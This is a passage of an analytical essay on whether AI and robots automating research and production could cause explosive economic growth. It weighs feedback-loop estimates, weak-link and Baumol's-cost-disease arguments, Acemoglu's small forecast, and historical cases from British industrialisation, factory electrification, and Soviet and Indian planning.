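The calibration is also questionable because past software progress came while laboratories were multiplying their computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* mentions this dependence as a possible obstacle to the loop. If researchers needed the extra computing power to find and test better algorithms, part of the apparent return to software research is a return to hardware, and it would shrink if computing power stopped growing.

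### How strong is the loop now?

A separate calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. They multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

1. The return to research. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
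2. The response of AI capability to more efficient software, which is about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.
3. The response of research productivity to AI capability, which is the hardest to measure.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. That makes the product about 0.6, which for now is below the required 1.

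The margin is uncertain in both directions. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has software efficiency improving tenfold a year. Using that rate instead of threefold raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the required figure to about 7 percent, which 9 percent would already exceed. But research effort may also have grown much faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the required figure, perhaps by just as much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Only the laboratories have the data to settle how large each correction should be.

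Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. An AI system might become excellent at making AI software more efficient but stay mediocre at designing a milling machine. Software progress could then accelerate for years without starting an industrial revolution.

### Software, chip design and chip production

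In a 2025 Forethought essay, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide the feedback into three loops and roughly estimate the odds that each could keep accelerating by itself.

| Loop | Work that machines take over | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips and chipmaking equipment | Many months to adapt factories and produce new chips | 65% |
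| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 80% |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can record how their own staff do it. It expects chip research to follow, because the tasks are more varied and specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person. Chip production would come last because it also needs capable robots. The effects of these three feedback loops would add up. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together and 90 percent for all three.

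The slowest loop, chip production, has the best odds because it is mostly copying. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already puts this loop on the borderline between steady and accelerating growth, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Software lacks this advantage because every gain has to come from a new idea. The percentages are judgements, and the 50 percent for software is about what one would expect from an estimate of 1.2 with a range that extends well below 1.

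Software might produce an early burst of progress that fades, followed by a slower but longer-lasting acceleration in chips and factories. Forethought also considers it fairly plausible that progress will begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and become extremely fast only later.

### What the delays do to a singularity

Ord argues that these delays change the mathematics as well as the timetable. The feedback equation assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately, but somebody has to train the model or build the factory first. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip around the loop takes.

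If each round of improvement takes one unit of time in the earlier case with *b* = −0.5, technology goes from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15, 76 and 740. At *t* = 2, where the smooth equation has no finite value, the level is only 4.8. Growth still accelerates at every step, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period.

Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. A 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff shows how this could happen in theory. If AIs doing the research double the speed of computers in two years, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years. Building factories and training models presumably takes some minimum time, so Ord instead expects growth to speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a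 much higher exponential rate, and finally level off as it approaches a limit.

This makes the date on which an equation goes to infinity a poor forecast, which weakens the prediction of a "singularity within six years" more than it weakens the case for acceleration. Ord notes that running AI research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year, even with no further feedback. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* argues that the usual equation cannot show how uncertain the singularity's date is or how a delay in deployment would change it. According to Ord, measurements cannot settle the matter early either, because returns that are strong for a limited period could still weaken later.

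### Learning from building robots

Most of this work is about AI research, while the threshold claim is about machines in general. For physical machines, the usual evidence is the experience curve, a pattern found in many industries in which a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

In its 2025 note on the industrial explosion, Forethought found no reliable curve for how robot costs fall as production grows, so it used figures from other industries. Halving costs took 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware, 1 to 10 in chemicals and 2 to 10 in energy. From these and similar figures, Forethought estimated that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

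That estimate fits into the feedback equation if *y* stands for the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings, *b* is −1/*n*, so two doublings correspond to the −0.5 case. Suppose robots start by doubling once a year and get cheaper in steps, so that their growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the three after that take nine months. Continued without end, the series adds up to six years. With one doubling per step the total is two years, and with five it is ten. Generation times would interrupt the series, as they would in software.

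I suspect the lower end of the range is too optimistic, since these curves come from industries where a doubling usually took years. Engineers had that time to study and improve the last design, so some of the savings probably came from the passage of time rather than from production. Forethought's comparison also mixes two kinds of evidence. Its entries for the whole economy, farming and Moore's law come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort rather than the quantity produced. Treating the two as equivalent makes sense only if research grows in step with production, which could happen in an automated economy if a fixed share of the machines did research.

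Forethought still expects physical technology to accelerate more slowly than AI. It guesses that robot technology becomes twice as efficient every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Developers can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as they have trained it, but manufacturers would need years to build a million copies of the first good robot.

### Why copying and design reinforce each other

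The strongest theoretical result in favour of acceleration applies when machines do both production and research. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then heads for a singularity however quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as nothing essential is in fixed supply and extra researchers still add something. Copying alone makes the number of machines grow exponentially. If a constant share of them do research, research effort also grows exponentially, which keeps technology improving even if each new idea takes far more work than the last. The improvements then let the machines copy themselves faster.

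*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that has no researchers. In the model, production generates data, which makes AI better at the task that produced it. If the number of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls in the long run according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share were 1/*t* after *t* years, for example, it would take ten years to fall from 10 percent to 5 percent and another twenty to reach 2.5 percent.

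When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even if returns to data diminish steeply and equipment wears out quickly. Wages eventually stagnate because workers' tasks supply the data that trains their replacements. The model has no generation time, so Ord's objection to a literal singularity also applies to it. The comparison is still useful because machines learn the same way in both versions of the model, and growth explodes only in the version where the economy can also build more of them.

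## The case that weak links prevent a sharp break

In the models that produce explosive growth, machines eventually do all the research or all the production. Many economists expect machines to do only part of this work for decades and argue that the remaining weak links would keep growth moderate.

The economist Charles Jones, who wrote the 1995 equation for research, makes this argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). People now have about 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one. In slides for the essay, Jones also gives physical examples of weak links, such as the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chip factories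 depend on. He concludes in the slides that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!"

### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, works through wages. If factory workers become twice as productive and nurses do not, factories can afford higher wages, and hospitals have to raise pay to keep their nurses. Each nurse still looks after the same number of patients, so care becomes more expensive. If people go on buying about as much care as before, it takes a growing share of their spending, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards that of nursing.

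In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI, which they treated as the latest form of automation. In their model, machines take over one task after another. This lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output, but it also spreads the existing machines over more work. The tasks that machines do well become cheap and take a smaller share of spending. Growth can therefore stay steady while automation continues, which fits the historical record. Jones and Tonetti write in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that the 2019 model also allows growth to explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

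### What happens when some tasks become free

The effect of partial automation depends on the elasticity of substitution *e*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *e* is below 1, a shortage of one task limits how much output can grow by doing more of the others.

The arithmetic is simplest when *e* is 0.5, because output then behaves like average speed on a journey. A driver who covers half the distance instantly only doubles the average speed, since the other half takes as long as before. Likewise, if half of all spending goes on tasks that become free, output doubles. The people and equipment that used to do those tasks can then move to the remaining ones and double the work done there, which doubles output again, to four times its original level.

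For any share *a* of spending, making the tasks free multiplies output by (1 − *a*)^(−*e*/(1 − *e*)), and moving the freed workers and equipment multiplies it by a further 1/(1 − *a*). Together these give

(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *e*))

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Nobody moves, *e* = 0.3 | Everybody moves, *e* near 0 | Everybody moves, *e* = 0.3 | Everybody moves, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
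| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.04 times |
| A third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.25 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so even unlimited free software would raise output by only a few percent. Jones and Tonetti count all cognitive work as a third of GDP, or half of labour income, and calculate that making it free would raise GDP by 18 percent (19 percent without their rounding). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the 19 percent as a reason to expect modest growth.

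That figure applies if every displaced office worker stays idle. If they all found equally useful work in the remaining tasks, the gain would be nearly 80 percent. The actual gain would presumably be somewhere in between, and closer to Jones and Tonetti's figure at first, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician.

The bottom row gives sceptics much less support. If 95 percent of spending went on tasks that became free, and everybody moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise at least twentyfold however poorly tasks substituted for each other. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same formula and finds a hundredfold increase if people keep a tenth of tasks and *e* is 0.5. It suggests that values of *e* below about a third would block massive increases. This concedes too much, since the formula still gives a 27-fold increase when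 *e* is 0.3 and a tenfold increase when it is near 0.

Researchers disagree about the value of *e*. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87. These all measure substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between tasks must be harder, so they use 0.3. They also point out that the share of business income earned by computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computers became far more powerful. One would expect the share to fall if *e* is below 1.

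So the formula supports the sceptics if AI takes over a third of the economy, and their opponents if it takes over nearly everything. It also assumes that machines can do unlimited work. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI supplied only nine times as much input to each task as people do, total output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Nor does the formula include how long the increase would take. A hundredfold increase means growth of 58 percent a year if spread over ten years, but less than 10 percent a year if spread over fifty.

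### Why automation has not raised growth so far

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67 percent to 19 percent, or about 1.7 percent a year. Dividing 1.7 by 1 − 0.3 gives productivity growth of about 2.4 percent a year, close to the 2.3 percent Jones and Tonetti find for workers over this period.

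Machines took over a roughly constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, which explains how automation could transform industry without speeding up growth. For growth to reach 20 percent, machines would have to take over about 14 percent of those tasks every year, eight times the past rate.

Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. The weak point is the estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it, and they call the measurement "heroic". If automation actually went at half the estimated rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

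Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving at the average rate for private business, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

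Their model also keeps investment at a fifth of output, which matters a great deal for the threshold claim. Its capital stock starts at 2.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of its value a year. Under the formula for copying, even a fully automated economy with those figures would grow at only 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. If it reinvested all its output, it would grow at 35 percent. Part of the slow growth therefore comes from assuming people would not invest more once machines could staff the new factories.

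Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects automation to happen earlier. Jones and Tonetti take the speed of automation from past data.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If growth were going to explode, signs might appear in advance. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model with a singularity and looked for such signs in economic data. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the workforce stays constant, machines improve by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25, so machines can increasingly replace people. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never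 changes.

In a paper, Nordhaus derived six predictions about the economy, and the data contradicted four of them. One prediction was that productivity growth would be speeding up, but it was slowing down. According to a forum post about the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

One of the signs has since become a little stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. At that pace it would still take about 150 years to reach 100 percent.

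The tests are good evidence that the economy was not gradually approaching a singularity in the 2010s, but they could easily miss a threshold. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy heading for an explosion looks the same for 75 years as one where 3 percent of tasks are never automated. If one AI system became able to do most of the remaining tasks at about the same time, earlier productivity figures would have given little warning.

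### Acemoglu's small estimate

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. The best-known low forecast comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses Hulten's theorem, which says that a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks the calculation into four assumptions:

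- AI can affect 20 percent of tasks.
- Firms find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years.
- AI reduces costs on these tasks by 27 percent.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value they produce.

Multiplying the four gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent, and got 6.8 percent.

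The result is small mainly because Acemoglu's first two assumptions leave less than 5 percent of tasks in the calculation. Labour on those tasks makes up about 2.5 percent of the economy. Even if that work became free and everyone moved to other tasks, output would rise by only about 5 percent under the weak-link formula with *e* at 0.5.

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives the productivity gain as roughly 0.55 percent. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that Acemoglu still expects AI to add about 1.5 percent to GDP over ten years and calls the task estimate "no more than a guesstimate". According to Inc. Russia, he acknowledges that AI models have advanced faster than expected but says firms still have few applications they can easily adopt.

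Binder objects that the forecast in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. Acemoglu says he considered how AI might develop through the late 2020s. Either way, the forecast covers simple office and cognitive tasks, so it has little bearing on an economy where machines do nearly all the work.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach with three sets of assumptions. GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger than it would be without AI (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). In the last case, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work. The twentyfold difference between the lowest and highest figures comes from the assumptions, so the weak-link approach does not by itself imply a small effect on GDP.

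### Could freed workers do the last tasks?

Binder replies that factories can multiply without babysitters or singers, and that freed workers could do any last tasks the factories still needed. He calculates twentyfold growth if people keep one task in twenty. This matches the gain in the table with *e* near 0, so Binder already assumes that tasks cannot replace each other at all.

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that might need people for decades: caring for a dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the last two could delay a factory. Jones's slides also list finding supplies, controlling quality and delivering on time. Acemoglu expects manufacturing and construction to automate later than office work, because robots are limited and AI has a poor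 understanding of space and of cause and effect.

Some of these tasks would be easier in an economy built for robots. Wiring an old building is difficult partly because every old building is different, whereas a new factory could have standard panels and connectors that a robot can reach. Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because engineers designed every process around human hands. People could also do some of the remaining work from a distance, as operators have done with radioactive material since the late 1940s using remote manipulators, so freed workers would not always have to move to the factory.

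Skill is a more serious obstacle. Suppose people do 5 percent of the work and only one in ten of the other workers can learn to do it. The number of people available for that work then rises from 5 to 14.5 in every hundred, so output can grow not quite threefold before labour runs short again. At Binder's growth rate of 0.79, that would take about sixteen months, compared with almost four years if everyone could learn.

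Training would also have to keep up with growth. If output doubled every year and a trade took four years to learn, the economy would need sixteen times as many workers in that trade by the time the first trainees finished, so it would have to start with fifteen trainees for every existing worker. AI coaching could make training much faster, but it could also be less reliable for dangerous work such as high-voltage repairs.

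At the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business, people's share of tasks would take nearly 80 years to fall from 19 percent to 5 percent. At the faster pace implied by their figures for the computer industry, it would take a little over 30 years. Binder expects the last human tasks to be automated much sooner, because AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot. Also, the fewer people there were to do a job that held up whole industries, the more a firm could earn by automating it.

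Binder's argument therefore works well against the claim that babysitting and singing are weak links, and fairly well for simple factory work that most people could learn. It is weakest for skilled repair and installation, where a shortage could interrupt growth after one or two doublings, though output would already be well above today's level.

### The other objections

In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, defined as at least 30 percent a year. They think regulation is unlikely to block it. They take fixed inputs such as land and energy more seriously, but complain that critics seldom calculate how much growth these would allow. They find it less convincing that people will refuse goods made by AI, because this argument tends to underestimate AI that can do almost any kind of work. Based on these judgements, they put the odds of explosive growth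 this century at roughly even.

The review dates from 2023, and some of its numbers are already old. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed to replace one worker costs about $15,000. In their simplest model, with a fifth of output invested, that is just cheap enough for growth of 30 percent. If matching the human brain took ten times as much computing, growth at 2023 prices would fall short of 30 percent. They expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would cut the $15,000 to around $6,000 by the end of 2026.

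A harder problem is that the calculation has no weak links. It sets the elasticity of substitution between workers and machinery at 1, so enough cheap AI workers can make up for missing equipment. Without that assumption, the economy has to build the equipment as well. The economy in the earlier copying example, with fixed equipment needs and a fifth of output reinvested, grew only 6 percent a year.

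### How factories can multiply while GDP hardly grows

Some of the disagreement comes from the gap between physical output and GDP, and that gap can become very large within a few years. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on care from other people, with *e* at 0.5. Robots make all the goods and double their output every year, while the amount of care stays the same.

| Year | Factory output | Goods' share of spending | GDP growth during the year |
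|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 3% |

After ten years the factories make about a thousand times as much as at the start, but GDP has not quite doubled.

AI already shows a gap of this kind. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) reports Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey's estimate that spending on AI computing is about $250 billion a year. According to Import AI, their figures show the American AI sector's quality-adjusted output growing about 2,600 percent a year. Because the price of each unit keeps falling, AI companies' revenues grow far more slowly than use does, and little of the increase shows up in GDP.

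In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) rely partly on this effect. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but consider GDP growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would require AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. It would also require willing buyers and investors, no destructive AI-driven cyberattacks, and an explosion in technology from automated research.

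Physical output could grow explosively without all of these. Binder's calculation includes no research, and factories can multiply even if their products make up a shrinking share of what people buy. So Moll and Imas could be right about GDP even if Binder is right about steel, machines and electricity.

But the two measures diverge only if people spend little on new factories. GDP counts the machines firms buy as well as the goods households buy. If owners kept spending half of the economy's income on machines and buildings, and production of both doubled every year, that production alone would add about 35 percentage points to GDP growth. Binder expects owners to reinvest most of what their machines produce to stay competitive. If they do, measured growth would be explosive too, and Moll and Imas's forecast would be wrong.

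The difference between GDP and physical output does not settle whether factories could multiply without more people. Acemoglu's doubts about robots in manufacturing and construction apply to physical production itself, so if he is right, physical output will grow slowly as well as GDP.

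## The case from history that industrial change is gradual

Machines have been making other machines for about two hundred years, yet the economies of rich countries still grow by only about 2 percent a year. If building machines with machines were enough to start a new industrial revolution, one should arguably have started in Victorian Britain. People who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies rely heavily on this record, much of which economic historians have measured.

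### How machines took over machine-making

Before about 1800, the accuracy of a machine part depended on the skill of the person who made it. A turner held the cutting tool by hand against a spinning piece of metal, and needed years of practice to cut a true cylinder or an even screw. The London engineer Henry Maudslay clamped the tool in a slide rest, a holder that moves along a straight metal guide when someone turns a handle. The straightness of the cut then depended on the guide, so a lathe with accurate guides could make accurate guides for the next lathe. Others had built slide rests earlier, but Maudslay's lathes made precise work in metal routine.

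The savings in labor could be large. Between 1802 and 1808, Maudslay built about 45 machines, designed by Marc Brunel, to make pulley blocks for the Royal Navy at Portsmouth. Ten men with little training could then do the work of 110 skilled men.

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx gave a reason to expect that building machines with machines would matter for growth. Early factories had bought their machines from craftsmen, whose numbers could rise "only gradually, and not by leaps and bounds", and this slowed every industry that wanted machines. Industry escaped this limit when it began to use machines to build machines. Self-reproducing capital has to be circular, and one of Marx's examples is that a steam engine drove the boring machine, while only a boring machine could make the cylinders of large steam engines. But the change took decades. According to Marx, machines gradually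 took over machine-making from the start of the nineteenth century, and the giant tools that shaped parts for large engines arrived only in the decade before 1866.

Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* describes how American makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold different products but all had to cut metal to accurate shapes. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. It allowed a toolmaker to solve a problem for one customer and sell the solution to the others. In 1862, for example, Brown & Sharpe built a milling machine for a musket factory to cut the grooves in drills, and it proved useful in almost any metal workshop. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the same idea to computing and emphasises how competing toolmakers built up a shared pool of knowledge.

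Nineteenth-century industry already had a version of the loop in which better machine tools help to make better machine tools. But people designed every tool, and progress was slow. Ristuccia and Tooze note that mass-producing bicycles and pedal-driven sewing machines was still a considerable challenge in the late nineteenth century, almost a hundred years after Maudslay's first lathes. It is harder to say how quickly the stock of machine tools grew, because McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, found the American data for the period very poor.

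### What it did to growth

Until the 1980s, many economists believed that British output had grown by 2.7 percent a year between 1801 and 1830, fast enough to double in 26 years. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley showed that this was much too high. In *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates implied. Historians knew more about industrial output at the end of the period than at the start, so slower growth meant that Britain already had almost twice as much industry in the middle of the eighteenth century as they had thought.

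Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the whole period with better data.

| Period | Output | Machines and buildings | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
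| 1830–1856 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 1856–1873 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 1873–1913 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

These are annual growth rates. Growth rose from 0.7 to 2.4 percent, but the change took about a century, without the sudden "take-off" that the economist W. W. Rostow had placed at the end of the eighteenth century. Crafts warns that the figures for hours worked, the weakest of the set, are not very reliable.

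The table also allows a rough check on Marx. If a shortage of machine-makers had been holding industry back, the stock of machines should have grown faster once giant machine tools arrived around 1860. Instead, it grew more slowly than in the previous quarter-century, while output grew at the same rate as before. The slowdown may not mean much, because the earlier figure includes the railway boom of the 1840s. Output per hour grew almost twice as fast as before, while hours worked hardly rose. Better machines did not set off explosive growth, but they seem to have been valuable in letting Britain keep growing with little extra labour.

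Steam made even less difference at first. Crafts estimates that between 1760 and 1830 it raised productivity growth by no more than 0.014 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 1 percent over seventy years. The IMF (2025) explains that the effect was small because the industries that used steam were only a small part of the economy. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) found that steam's contribution peaked roughly a century after James Watt's invention, once high-pressure engines had made steam power much cheaper.

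Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the new national estimates obscured radical change in particular industries and regions. For example, Britain's use of raw cotton rose roughly eightfold between 1780 and 1800, or about 10 percent a year, while the whole economy grew 1.5 percent a year. Similarly fast growth in robot manufacturing could be easy to miss in national statistics until robots made up a large part of the economy.

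Wages took even longer to rise. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then caught up over the rest of the century, and Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, rejects the idea that the period shows a new technology badly damaging living standards. The threshold claim concerns output, so lagging wages are not evidence against it, but output per worker also grew slowly, at just over 0.6 percent a year.

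Crafts also argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered mainly because it brought a new method of invention, and that rapid productivity growth came later. This fits the view that design is decisive, but the new method took several generations to noticeably raise the growth rate.

### Forty years to electrify a factory

Electricity is the usual example of a delay that had little to do with the technology itself. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, who compared the dynamo with the computer in 1990, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

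The layout of the factories was largely to blame. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran down from the shaft to each machine. Builders made these factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and a manager who wanted to run one machine had to turn the whole shaft. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the steam engine with one big motor, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then be on one floor, with the machines in the order the work required, but this often meant a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked.

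David attributed about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electric motors. In figures Crafts cites, economy-wide productivity growth, after allowing for extra machines and labour, rose from 0.4 percent a year before 1890 to 1.3 percent by 1905 and 1.5 percent after that. Much of this increase came while factories still used little electricity, so electrification cannot explain all of it. Growth almost quadrupled, but it rose by only about one percentage point.

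An industrial explosion might shorten this kind of delay. If output doubled every year, half of all factories would be less than a year old, and few owners would be stuck with an outdated building. In an economy growing at 4 percent, new buildings take 17 years to outnumber the original ones. Fast growth would remove much of the obstacle that slowed electrification, but growth would first have to speed up while most factories were still old.

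### Two countries that tried to grow by making machines

Soviet and Indian planners set out to maximise the number of machines that make machines, which Victorian factory owners never did. The planners justified this with a growth model. The Soviet economist Grigory Feldman published the model in 1928, and the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis independently worked out nearly the same one in 1953.

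The model divides industry into factories that make machines and factories that make consumer goods, and planners decide how to split each year's new machines between them. Suppose machines never wear out and each new machine adds a third of its own value to yearly output. If a fifth of new machines go to the machine factories, machine production grows by a fifth of a third, or 6.7 percent, a year. If half of them do, it grows by 16.7 percent a year.

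| Year | Machines, if a fifth go to machine factories | Consumer goods | Machines, if half go to machine factories | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 | 14 | 105 | 22 | 102 |
| 10 | 19 | 126 | 47 | 127 |
| 20 | 36 | 195 | 218 | 298 |

People are slightly worse off for about ten years under the second plan and far better off after twenty years. Putting every new machine into machine factories gives the fastest growth, 33 percent a year, but consumers never get anything extra. This model is the copying formula with a planner choosing the rate of reinvestment, and it also contains no workers.

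The Soviet Union did not follow Feldman's model closely, and Feldman soon fell out of favour, but Stalin's five-year plans had the same priority. Most Western estimates put Soviet growth at about 5 or 6 percent a year between 1928 and 1940, which was fast for the time. The state seized grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery, which contributed to the famine of 1932–33 that killed millions. Growth also depended on moving peasants into industry, and the number of people in waged work roughly tripled in those twelve years.

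Once the Soviet Union's supply of spare peasants dwindled, adding machines raised output less. Growth fell from nearly 6 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s, although the country was investing a larger share of its output. In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman estimated that the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in Soviet industry was about 0.4, low enough for a shortage of workers to limit how much extra machines could add to output. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer later confirmed that this could explain the slowdown, but so could slower technological progress. Either way, the Soviet Union is the clearest case of a country that kept adding machines and was held back by a fixed workforce.

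India is harder to reconcile with the threshold claim, because it had plenty of workers. Mahalanobis's model shaped the Second Five-Year Plan of 1956 to 1961, under which the government built steelworks and heavy engineering plants. The government aimed for growth of 5 percent a year, and the economy grew by a little over 4 percent. Over the three decades from 1950, growth averaged about 3.5 percent. Within two years of the plan's start, the country ran short of foreign currency because it had to import much of the equipment. Food was also scarce, which made it harder to feed the new factory workers. Many state plants ran well below capacity, partly because of poor management and late deliveries.

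An automated economy would not need food for its workforce, and the world as a whole has nowhere to import from, but idle plants could still limit growth. Binder's growth rates depend heavily on how many hours plants run, so an economy that ran its robots as badly as India ran its heavy engineering plants would fall far short of them. Binder would presumably reply that AI could manage factories better than Indian ministries did. That seems likely, but it is another ability the machines would need.

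### Growth has sped up before

Growth of 2 percent a year looks less permanent over a much longer span of history. In a 2008 essay, Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became almost 300 times faster with farming, then 60 times faster again with industry. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

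Hanson also pointed out that each change was quick compared with the doubling time before it. British growth took a century to accelerate, which was a ninth of a farming-era doubling. A ninth of the current 15-year doubling time would be about 20 months. A slow Industrial Revolution could therefore be followed by a fast one, but this extrapolates from two examples.

In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer described the past as one continuous acceleration. He argued that a larger population produces more ideas, and that for most of history better technology allowed more people to survive. The population's growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. This corresponds to a *b* of −1 in the feedback equation for technology. Kremer found that the pattern fitted world population estimates from a million years ago until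 the twentieth century.

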